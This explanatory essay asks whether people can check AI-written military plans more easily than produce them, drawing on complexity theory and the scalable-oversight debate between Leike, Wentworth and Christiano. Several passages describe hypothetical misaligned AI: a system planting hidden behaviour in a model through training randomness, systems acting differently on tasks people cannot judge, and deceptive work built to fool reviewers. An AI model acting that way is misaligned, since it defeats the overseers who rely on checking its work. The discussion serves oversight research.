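# Is checking a military plan easier than producing one? The P-versus-NP analogy and its limits

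## What does it mean that checking is easier than producing?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Its best-known open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most researchers suspect that it cannot. People outside the field use a looser version of the idea, that checking is easier than producing. Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* introduces it with the example of a party guest who wonders whether she already knows anyone in the room. If the host points out Rose, next to the dessert tray, the guest can confirm with one glance that she knows her. Without the hint, she has to go around the whole room and look at each person.

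Anyone who must approve a military plan written by an AI system would like checking the plan to be easier than producing it. The mathematics behind this rule is narrower than the rule itself, and a small logistics problem can show its limits.

### A convoy with 20 depots

A supply convoy must leave its base, visit each of 20 depots once in any order, and return within 48 hours. The planner has a table of driving times between every pair of the 21 places, with 210 entries if each drive takes the same time in both directions. The planner must determine whether any route meets the deadline.

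The convoy can drive to any of 20 depots first, then to any of the remaining 19, and so on. That gives 20 × 19 × ... × 1 possible sequences, written 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 77 years to try them all.

Suppose a colleague proposes one route. The checker confirms that each depot appears once, looks up 21 driving times (one for each depot and one for the way home), adds them and compares the total with 48 hours. This takes a few minutes by hand. The checker does not need to know how the colleague found the route, or to trust the colleague, because these checks would expose a bad route whoever proposed it.

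Complexity theorists call such a route a certificate: a short proof that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly. The term belongs to a pair of definitions, both about yes-or-no problems that come in all sizes. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

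the answer is "yes" if and only if some string w, of length at most p(|x|), makes V accept the pair (x, w).

For the convoy, x is the table of driving times with the deadline, w is the route, and V is the procedure that ticks off the stops and adds up the times. The "if and only if" means that V accepts some certificate whenever the true answer is "yes", and accepts none when it is "no".

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the certificate and check the answer by solving the problem themselves. In this coarse sense, checking is never harder than solving for problems in these two classes. It is still unknown whether checking is ever easier in this sense, that is, whether any problem in NP lies outside P.

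### What P ≠ NP would and would not mean

If P and NP differ, then at least one problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Richard Karp recalls in *P Versus NP* that his 1972 paper on reducibility gave a technique for showing, for thousands of problems from science, engineering and commerce, that an efficient algorithm for any one of them would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. These problems are called NP-complete, and the convoy's question, known as the travelling salesman problem with a distance budget, is one of them. So P ≠ NP would mean that no algorithm answers the convoy's question in polynomial time for every possible table of driving times.

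Nobody has proved that checking is easier than producing. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a long list of small logical conditions all at once, takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. The new running time is still far above polynomial. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), had not verified the proof but thought it safe to give the hypothesis up. He also pointed out that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

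A month later Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain function of a matrix. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* stressed that this is a separate question and that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked the company's proof. A program called Lean had checked it, confirming that each formal step follows from the ones before it. Lean cannot determine whether the formal statements capture everything the accompanying paper claims, so a person still has to read them.

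Specialists have changed their beliefs only slightly. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% after the algebraic result. Specialists disagree more about when a proof will come. A day after giving that figure, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow, responding to the same events in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), repeated that he believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine.

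Whether P equals NP matters less to someone routing a real convoy than the problem's fame suggests. P ≠ NP is a statement about how work grows as inputs get larger, and 20 depots is one fixed size. The planner also doesn't need to try all 20! orders. A faster method considers each set of depots and each possible last stop within it, and keeps only the fastest route that covers the set and ends there, since the order of the earlier stops doesn't affect the rest of the trip. Twenty depots form about a million sets, and a laptop can finish the job in seconds. But according to Computational Complexity, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman still take roughly 2^n time, so the difficulty returns as the number of depots grows.

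| Depots (n) | Legs the checker adds | Rough work for the best known methods (2^n) | Possible orders (n!) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | about 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 21 | about 1 million | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 40 | 41 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 8.2 × 10^47 |
| 60 | 61 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8.3 × 10^81 |

Each additional depot doubles the solver's work but gives the checker only one more number to add. The conjecture is about this widening gap, not the difficulty of any particular convoy.

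The conjecture also concerns worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for the convoy problem goes wrong on some tables of driving times, but those tables may be ones that no road network would ever produce. How often hard problems are actually hard is a research question of its own, and one of those that Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) follows. Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity makes the practical point in both directions. P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks do perfectly well on the problems people care about, and P = NP could be true by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to run. (An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial. On 20 depots it would take more than 10^130 of them.)

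The slogan leaves out that NP contains, by definition, only problems with a quick check. P ≠ NP would therefore mean that some of these problems have no quick solution. It would give no reason to expect a task from ordinary life, or from a headquarters, to have a quick check. The convoy problem loses its quick check if the orders change from "be back within 48 hours" to "find the fastest route". The colleague can still hand over a route and the checker can still add up its 21 legs, but the total doesn't show whether one of the other 2.4 × 10^18 possible routes is faster.

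### A route proves "yes"; what proves "no"?

If no route meets the deadline, the colleague could prove it by listing every order of stops with its total time, but the list would be too long to read. NP requires a short proof only when the answer is yes, and here that proof is a route that meets the deadline. When no such route exists, nobody knows a type of proof that is comparably short for every table of driving times.

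coNP, the counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose "no" answers have a short, quickly checked proof. "Does every route take longer than 48 hours?" is one such problem, because a single 47-hour route proves that the answer is "no". One counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but a true claim of this kind may have no short proof. Nobody has proved whether NP and coNP are the same class. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, so a proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ.

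Sometimes there is a short proof that no route works. If one of the depots lies 25 hours' drive from every other place on the map, the convoy needs 25 hours to reach it and 25 to leave it, and that sum rules out every route at once. Some whole families of problems have short proofs of this kind. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of linear programming, the standard technique for allocating resources under simple proportional constraints, where the solver can produce a certificate that its answer is the best possible. A phone could confirm a solution that might take a large computer to find. But Cook also observes that proving that no solution exists is typically harder, since it is hard to know when one has looked long enough.

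Checking the length of a route is much easier than proving that no shorter one exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an example. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm the length. By June, other researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. It took until 20 May 2004, fourteen months after Helsgaun found his route, to prove that no shorter one existed, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

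The commentary in Eurasia Review sensibly concludes from this that a system that proposes a plan should also report how far the plan might be from the best one, where it can compute such a bound. The bound existed for the Swedish tour because distance on a map is fixed and "shorter" has one meaning. The researchers also solved an enormous instance of an NP-complete problem and proved their solution optimal, which shows that hardness in the worst case doesn't rule out solving a particular large instance.

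### What an operational plan contains

An operational plan sets out how to use forces over time and space to reach a military objective against an opponent. The convoy could be one part of such a plan. Suppose a brigade supplied by the 20 depots has orders to take a river crossing and hold it for two weeks.

The plan starts from an objective, which here is friendly control of the crossing for fourteen days. It rests on assumptions, which are statements the planners must treat as true to continue planning, such as that the road bridge south of the river can bear the weight of fuel trucks or that a neighbouring state will allow overflights. It assigns tasks so that each unit knows what to do and why, and it sets timings, because the engineers must have the second bridge up before the heavy vehicles arrive. It allocates resources, including fuel, ammunition, transport and the hours that crews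 can work. It also includes branches and sequels. Branches are alternatives in case events don't go as expected, such as a different approach road if the bridge is down. Sequels are the operations that follow, which depend on how the present one ends. They might include a further advance if the crossing is captured quickly, or a defence of the near bank if it is not.

The 2017 edition of *Joint Planning*, the American armed forces' doctrine for operations involving more than one service, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels to a larger campaign plan. It also added a requirement that planners identify operational and strategic risk for decision-makers. Later editions have replaced it, but its vocabulary is still common among Western staffs.

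*Joint Operation Planning Process*, a set of training slides on the same doctrine, describes such a plan as the shared work of the commander, the staff, subordinate commanders and other partners. They examine the mission and then develop several courses of action (COAs), each a candidate way to carry it out. The brigade might force the crossing at the bridge, or cross by boat ten kilometres upstream and take the bridge from behind. The staff analyse each candidate, set criteria, list advantages and disadvantages, and compare the candidates. Then the commander chooses one. The staff expand it into a full plan or order, with a chart showing what each unit does and when, and the commander approves the finished document. For plans made by the combatant commands, the highest American headquarters for a region or a function, the choice goes higher. *Joint Planning* requires these commands to offer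 multiple feasible options to support decisions by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense.

Commanders in this system already approve plans by judging, in little time, work that others took much longer to produce. They rely on experience, the chance to question the people who did the work, and some knowledge of how far to trust each of them, rather than redoing the staff's calculations. An AI system that drafts the courses of action, or the whole plan, takes over the staff's role and may come to draft them better than the staff could.

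Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, with AI assistance, judge work they could not do or fully evaluate alone. Many of these methods rest on the hope that checking is easier than producing in other kinds of work, as it is in the convoy example, so that a weaker judge can still tell a good product from a bad one.

You can check the convoy's route without trusting whoever planned it, because all you need is the table of driving times, the deadline and 21 additions. A plan to take and hold a river crossing also sets out its tasks and timings in order, and a commander has perhaps an evening to read it. If an AI system wrote that plan, can the commander check it without trusting the system?

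## Why do AI safety researchers rely on checking being easier?

AI developers already face a version of the commander's problem. They train their systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which one people prefer, and the developer trains the system to write answers that this second model scores highly. This works only while people can tell the better answer from the worse one, and the tasks are getting harder faster than people are getting better at comparing the answers.

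In December 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people could still keep up. (Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) One of his five reasons was that evaluation is easier than generation, which he called "a very general principle that holds across many domains". As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

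1. Judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. An AI assistant can make judging easier still, for example by pointing out flaws for a person to confirm.
3. Developers can train that assistant on work that people are already able to judge.
4. So a person with an assistant can supervise an AI system that does the work better than the person could.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike gave the example of an AI system that writes an entire code base. Nobody could reliably find every bug by reading it. But if a second system names a line, and an input that makes the line go wrong, a programmer can check whether that is true. Leike arranged such tasks in levels, in a scheme known as recursive reward modelling. People can judge level-one tasks unaided. They can judge level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, level-three tasks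 with a level-two assistant, and so on. Leike doesn't expect the scheme to work at every level. He thinks it only has to go far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

He told the audience that the hard part is knowing when to trust the assistant. At the higher levels, it does work that nobody can judge directly, and a capable system might learn to recognise those tasks and behave differently on them. Even a bug report can move up a level if proving the bug exists requires a complicated test that may have bugs of its own.

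The first premise is also only a comparison, so it doesn't establish how hard either task is. Suppose planning the river crossing required ten years of training and judging the plan required eight. Judging would be easier, but a commander with five years of training could do neither, and the assistant would have to supply the expertise the commander lacked.

### Leike's five kinds of evidence

Leike begins with formal problems, citing the common belief that P ≠ NP. He adds that most of the problems it concerns have been harder to solve than to check with every algorithm people have devised. He then gives examples from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play like the professionals, and if they couldn't, nobody would watch. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees than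 the employees spend working, and if the evaluations were useless, companies that skipped them would outcompete those that didn't. His last example is academic research, where reviewers judge in hours papers that took months to write.

He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is really yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory, so poor products often fill the market.

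Some of the everyday evidence that checking is easier depends on seeing results. A football crowd can look at the scoreboard, and an employer can watch an employee for a year. Leike said in his talk that chess is easy to evaluate because you can see who won without understanding the strategy, though his essay grants that judging a position during the game can be difficult. A commander who approves a plan has to judge it before anyone carries it out, so football and chess support a weaker claim about plans than they seem to.

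### What agreement between reviewers proves

Peer review is a closer match, since reviewers judge a finished document. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. He reports that committees of reviewers still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on the papers chosen for special presentation.

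The 77% comes from an experiment that the conference's organisers ran in 2021. They gave each of 882 papers to two independent committees without telling the committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The two disagreed on 23% of the papers. But each committee accepted only about 23% of its papers, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35%. The 94% probably comes from subtracting the experiment's 5.8% disagreement rate on which papers to choose for talks and other highlights from 100%. One committee would have highlighted 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. The agreement rate was high mainly because both committees left most papers unhighlighted.

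| Decision | Committees agreed | Lottery would agree | One committee's choices that the other did not make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77% | 65% | 50.6% |
| Highlight or not | 94% | about 94% | 88.8% |

As Leike says, the reviewers did detect something in their 12 hours, but much less than one might infer from the 77% figure. They barely agreed on which papers were the best, which is awkward for a commander who wants the strongest of several sound courses of action.

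Two committees can also agree on a paper because both missed the same error, so agreement doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. Testing whether they do requires knowing where the errors are. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers who took part found about three or fewer of the nine errors in each paper. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 test in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. These were medical reviewers, and machine-learning reviewers might do better or worse. But finding a paper's faults is clearly a different skill from approving it, and a commander needs to be able to find the faults in a plan.

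Leike concluded that the principle seems true at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he didn't claim that such papers advance knowledge.

### Leike's two caveats

Leike's first caveat concerns work designed to deceive. He notes that Go programs that play better than any human still lose to simple tricks. He also imagines a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. Such a system could plant a hidden behaviour in the model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the code carefully and miss the flaw.

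Leike's second caveat is about feedback from the real world. Programmers usually check code by running it. If the code might contain something dangerous, they have to review it before they run it. He suspects that finding a hidden flaw could then be harder than rewriting the code from scratch, which would make evaluation harder than generation.

The second caveat always applies to military plans, because an army cannot test a plan by carrying it out before deciding whether to approve it. The first applies if the AI system that wrote the plan has its own reasons to mislead, or if the enemy has fed the system false information.

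Leike also discusses AI systems that can't explain all of what they've learned. Suppose a system predicts human biology very well and uses its predictions to design a drug, but can't explain why the drug works. People would need trials to tell whether the drug is safe, and the trials could miss side effects that develop slowly. Leike would reject work that an AI system offers without evidence, though he accepts that some of it would have been good. An AI planner might recommend crossing a river upstream because of a pattern in the enemy's past movements that it can't describe. A commander who follows Leike's rule would reject that plan, and might lose the battle using another plan that was easier to explain.

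### Wentworth's halting program

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the principle itself in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people who think about P versus NP take their intuition from problems in NP, so they can conclude only that checking is easier than producing where checking is already easy.

His counterexample concerns computer programs. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Producing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints "hello" is enough. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

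Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he got would halt, he would send it back.

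Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary. Someone who wants to fool you will look for a program that passes your test and raises no doubts in your mind, and you have to be ready for every trick they might choose. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if making an error carried a death sentence, nobody would feel competent to write papers either.

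Christiano's stronger reply concerned software security. An attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender has to watch the whole program, so he accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code is secure. But once someone points out a weakness, confirming it is usually easy, and AI systems can do the pointing out. He had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once they were shown where it was. (Debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, relies on the same idea.)

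Wentworth wasn't persuaded by the lack of counterexamples. He argued that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to recognise even when someone points to them. Christiano thought researchers could test this by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and that in software they could settle any dispute by carrying out the attack. A staff officer who warns that the enemy could destroy the second bridge on day three can't settle a dispute that way.

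### A correction about proofs

Another commenter pointed out that Wentworth had used complexity theory's terms loosely. The definitions of P and NP don't fix a method of proof, so whoever sets up the check may choose any method that is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. Under these definitions, checking can't be harder than producing, because the checker can always ignore the proof and solve the problem again.

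Another commenter applied this to the halting example, where the program's author gave no proof that it halts. Checking becomes easy again if the checker demands a proof along with the program and sends back any proof that is too hard to follow.

The correction is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help much in supervising a more capable system. Solving the problem again takes as much ability as producing the answer did, and the commander doesn't have enough. The correction also assumes that the solver can detect its own failures. An AI system can write a fluent plan for the river crossing without having determined whether the plan would work. Running the system again won't show whether it would, and demanding a proof helps only where one is available.

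### Which claims survive

Checking is easier than producing for many ordinary tasks, but not for all. Leike himself lists exceptions, and Wentworth is right that the most familiar examples come from a biased sample. He suggests that people outsource the work that is easiest to check, so the tasks we see others delegating successfully are mostly of that kind. Researchers therefore have to test the claim again for each new task.

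Christiano's point about flaws holds up better, because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. The NeurIPS experiment happened to test this. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged that the papers had a fatal flaw. In two other cases the committees couldn't agree on whether the flaw was fatal, so identifying a flaw doesn't always settle the matter. Another commenter in Wentworth's thread noted that you can keep fixing reported problems without ever knowing that none remain. As with the 47-hour route in the convoy problem, finding a fatal flaw settles the matter, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there isn't one. For the same reason, a different commenter placed the question of whether a plan hides something dangerous nearer to coNP than to NP.

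Christiano also argued that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough for delegating work to AI. This seems right for much delegated work. A company that catches one fraud in three will soon catch anyone who commits fraud regularly, and fraudsters know this. But a brigade crosses the river only once, so catching later faults can't make up for missing a fatal one. In the *BMJ* experiment, a reviewer found a given major error roughly 30% of the time. At that rate, one reviewer would miss a single fatal error in a plan about 70% of the time. Three reviewers who made their mistakes independently would all miss it about 34% of the time, and ten about 3%. The real figures would be worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

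Wentworth returned to the dispute in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he wrote that most of the goods in his house turn out, on close study, to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought them. A badly placed desk and screen, for instance, give him a sore neck hours later, and the cause takes some work to find. One critic objected that he had changed the claim, since noticing a refrigerator's flaws may still be easier than building a better refrigerator, even if buyers miss them. That is a fair defence of the comparison between checking and producing, but Wentworth's answer to another critic matters more for safety. He argued that a single essential property that is hard to check is enough to block delegation, however easy the other properties are to check. A river-crossing plan with perfect fuel tables, for example, can still fail if it depends on the enemy not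 noticing the boats.

### What makes some work easier to check

Whether checking is easier depends on the task. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) compares how hard different tasks are to do and to check. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. A diet such as "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make this training easier, which the table applies to the convoy route and to the plan for taking and holding the crossing.

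| Wei's condition | Convoy route within 48 hours | Plan to take and hold the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | On the objective, but perhaps not on acceptable losses |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, by computer | No |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only for the parts that are calculations |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Unknown before the operation |
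| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by total time | Only by criteria that the staff choose |

Wei's law is about training, but it also implies a problem for supervision. If he is right, AI planners will improve fastest at routes and fuel tables, where a person could have caught their mistakes anyway. But Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading every line. A staff could likewise collect road times and bridge limits before the AI system starts work.

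The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research in a similar way, by how hard it is to judge. In the easiest cases, someone looks at whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder, but its theories make predictions that experiments can test. What he calls conceptual research, such as an argument or an overall case that an AI system is safe, is the hardest because people can only think about whether it is right. He is uneasy about it because people have a poor record of settling questions by argument alone. The claim that a plan will defeat an enemy is nearly as hard to judge, at least until the operation begins.

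Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a product from judging the process behind it. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superhuman intelligence would be much weaker evidence. Commanders similarly take a thorough annex to a plan as a sign that somebody thought hard about the problem, but an AI system can produce one whether or not its reasoning was sound.

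In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic about alignment than ever, mainly because recent models had behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave. But he no longer argued from the general principle that evaluation is easier. His team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which people struggle to evaluate reliably, and had made little progress without really knowing why. He now relies on areas of research where people can measure progress, and he expects human experts to be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at about their own level. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, he writes, many current methods won't work in the same way, and that problem remains unsolved.

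For fuzzy tasks that are hard to evaluate, Leike suggests letting the models try many things and asking them to replicate the most interesting findings several times. A research team can do this easily, but an army can't fight the same battle several times to see how often its plan works. A commenter on the essay doubted that replication would be enough even in research, because closely related models are likely to make the same subtle mistakes and no independent group would notice them. A headquarters would have the same problem if it used one family of models both to write its plans and to check them for flaws.

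## Which parts of a military plan are easy to check?

Advocates of military AI have made much the same assumption as Leike. In 2023 analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent American group that studies technology and national security, argued that AI systems could draft detailed operations orders as long as a knowledgeable person checked them. According to Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT*, they compared the checker to an editor and acknowledged that checking would slow things down, but they expected the whole process to save time because people need far less time to check a draft than to write one.

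The article offers no measurements to support this claim, which is about time, not how many errors the checker finds. (The US Air Force has since run trials of AI-written plans.) But the analysts were thinking partly of work such as a battalion's logistics plan, which an AI system would turn into a detailed checklist of tasks. A computer can check many of those items in seconds, so their claim may be too modest for that kind of plan.

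### Fuel, time and other known limits

A feasibility check tests whether a plan fits known limits, whatever the enemy does. Suppose an AI system has written the brigade's plan for the river crossing. The staff could run at least six such checks, shown here with invented figures.

To check fuel and range, a checker needs the length of each leg, the fuel each vehicle carries and burns, and the places where it can refuel. The checker then subtracts the fuel used on each leg. A vehicle that carries 1,000 litres and burns 4 litres per kilometre has 280 litres left after a 180-kilometre approach, enough for another 70 kilometres. If the plan sends it 90 kilometres further without refuelling, it will stop 20 kilometres short.

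To check the timings, a program needs the duration of each task and a list of which tasks must finish before others can start. It goes through the tasks in order and checks that each one starts no earlier than the latest finish among the tasks it depends on. If the engineers reach the river at hour 6 and need five hours to build the second bridge, heavy vehicles can't start crossing at hour 10.

A checker has to keep a running total of each type of munition at each place, because a plan can have enough shells overall and still run out partway through. Guns that fire 300 shells a day need 4,200 over fourteen days, and an initial stock of 2,400 plus a delivery of 1,800 meets that total. But the initial stock lasts only eight days, so if the delivery arrives at the end of day 9, the guns have no shells that day.

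A computer can easily check a plan for airspace conflicts. Each aircraft, drone or artillery trajectory needs a block of airspace, defined by a ground area, a range of heights and a period of time. Two blocks conflict if they overlap in all three. Two hundred blocks make 19,900 pairs to compare, which would be tedious by hand.

To check lift capacity, the staff need the size and weight of the loads, the capacity of the boats, trucks or aircraft, and the time for a round trip. Thirty boats with twelve soldiers each carry 360 at a time, so 1,200 soldiers need four waves. If a round trip takes 40 minutes, the last wave leaves after two hours and lands 20 minutes later, so a plan that has everyone on the far bank within two hours is wrong.

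A program can also check some legal restrictions by comparing every strike and flight path with a list of the coordinates of hospitals and other protected sites, the borders of states that have refused overflight, and any limits on particular weapons. It won't flag a hospital that is missing from the list. It also can't determine whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, which the law of war requires commanders to consider as well.

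These checks are easy only if the plan is detailed enough. "The equipment will fit into 40 aircraft" is hard to check without a load plan, because the checker has to work out how to pack the aircraft, and packing problems of this kind are NP-complete. If a load plan lists what goes into each aircraft, the checker only has to add up weights and measure spaces. The load plan is a certificate, like the convoy's route, and a commander can refuse to consider a plan without one.

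### Choosing targets and scoring the choice

The clearest military example of the gap between finding and checking is weapon-target assignment, the problem of deciding which weapons to use against which targets. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, give a standard version. Every target has a value, every weapon has some chance of destroying each target, and each weapon can attack at most one. The planner wants to minimise the value that can be expected to survive:

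expected surviving value = Σⱼ wⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it. The product covers only the weapons assigned to that target, so it is the chance that all of them fail. Mammadov and colleagues add the cost of the weapons to this total, but the example below leaves out that cost.

Suppose the brigade has three weapons to use against an artillery battery and a radar near the crossing.

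| Weapon | Chance of destroying the battery (value 10) | Chance of destroying the radar (value 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If B and C attack the battery, the battery survives with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which leaves an expected surviving value of 1.5. If A attacks the radar, the radar survives with probability 0.2, which leaves 1.6. The assignment's score is the sum, 3.1. There are only eight ways to use all three weapons, so the staff can score every one.

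| Weapons against the battery | Weapons against the radar | Battery value left | Radar value left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | 0.30 | 8.00 | 8.30 |
| A, B | C | 0.60 | 5.60 | 6.20 |
| A, C | B | 1.00 | 6.40 | 7.40 |
| B, C | A | 1.50 | 1.60 | 3.10 |
| A | B, C | 2.00 | 4.48 | 6.48 |
| B | A, C | 3.00 | 1.12 | 4.12 |
| C | A, B | 5.00 | 1.28 | 6.28 |
| none | A, B, C | 10.00 | 0.90 | 10.90 |

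A common shortcut, the maximum marginal return algorithm, repeatedly makes whichever single assignment reduces the total most. Here it sends A against the battery, then C against the radar, then B against the battery, which gives a total of 6.20, twice the lowest possible. According to Mammadov and colleagues, the shortcut gives near-optimal solutions, but I chose these figures to make it fail.

A commander given this assignment could confirm the 6.20 with three multiplications and an addition, but couldn't tell from the sum that another assignment halves that figure.

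With 30 weapons and 10 targets, there are 10^30 ways to assign all the weapons, but scoring one assignment takes only 30 multiplications and nine additions. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete. As with the convoy, this result applies to the yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether any assignment brings the total below a given number. Mammadov and colleagues note that exact methods take exponential time and are impractical for large cases, so planners use shortcuts.

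Some versions of the problem are much easier to solve. If there are n interceptors and n targets, and each pairing has a fixed value that doesn't depend on the other pairings, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in about n³ steps, as *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) explains. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) shows that when the number of targets is fixed, an efficient algorithm can get as close to the best score as the user likes. The example with two targets therefore shows how to score an assignment but doesn't show why the general problem is hard.

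### Stepping through a plan

An assignment is a single decision, but an operational plan is a sequence of actions, each of which changes what is possible next. Computer scientists study such sequences in classical planning, where every action has fixed, known effects. The planner starts with a goal and a list of facts that are currently true. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can happen, and it adds facts to the list or removes them.

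A simple version of the crossing has three actions. Infantry can cross by boat if there are boats at the river. Engineers can build a bridge if they are at the river and the infantry hold the far bank. Tanks can cross if the bridge is up. A checker starts with a list of the facts that hold at the outset, confirms that the first action's conditions are on it, updates the list and moves on to the next action. If the goal is on the list at the end, the plan works. If the tanks are due to cross before the engineers have built the bridge, the checker stops at that step because the list doesn't show that the bridge is up.

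Planning researchers have automated this procedure. VAL, a program by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox, takes a formal description of the actions, the starting situation, the goal and a proposed plan, and checks whether the plan is valid. A plan with 500 actions in a world of 2,000 facts requires at most about a million comparisons per pass through the conditions, which a computer can do almost instantly. As with the convoy's route, the check is the same no matter who or what produced the plan.

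Finding out whether any plan exists is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this question is PSPACE-complete for classical planning. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

The planning problem isn't simply in NP, even though a written plan is easy to check, because a certificate has to be short and some valid plans are not. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc adds little to the description of the puzzle but roughly doubles the length of the solution. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and 40 take about 1.1 trillion. A validator could check each move easily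 but would take far too long to check them all.

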